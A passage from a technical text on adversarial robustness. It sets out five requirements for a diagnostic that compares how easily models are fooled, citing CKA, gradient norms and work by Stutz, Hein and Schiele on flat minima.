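1. It must capture behaviour away from the data. CKA was 0.99 for the two-coordinate models, although one was ten times easier to fool.
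2. It must cover the directions that the threat model allows. A sensitivity comparison limited to the data's leading principal component gave those same two models a perfect similarity score.
3. It must measure the response relative to the margin. A gradient norm alone can't distinguish an input with a large margin from one close to the boundary.
4. It must reflect changes as large as the threat model allows. Derivatives miss the fragility of a model that rounds its inputs.
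5. It must ignore rescaling that preserves the function. A hidden layer's Jacobian norm fails this test, because it grows even when the next layer cancels the scaling.

The last requirement also applies to measures based on a network's weights. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured how much the loss on attacked images rises when the weights change. They designed their measures to be unaffected by scale so that they could compare models fairly. However, a diagnostic can be unaffected by changes that matter, such as a rescaling that the next layer does not cancel. Klabunde and colleagues recommend in their survey that a similarity measure be unaffected by exactly those changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand.
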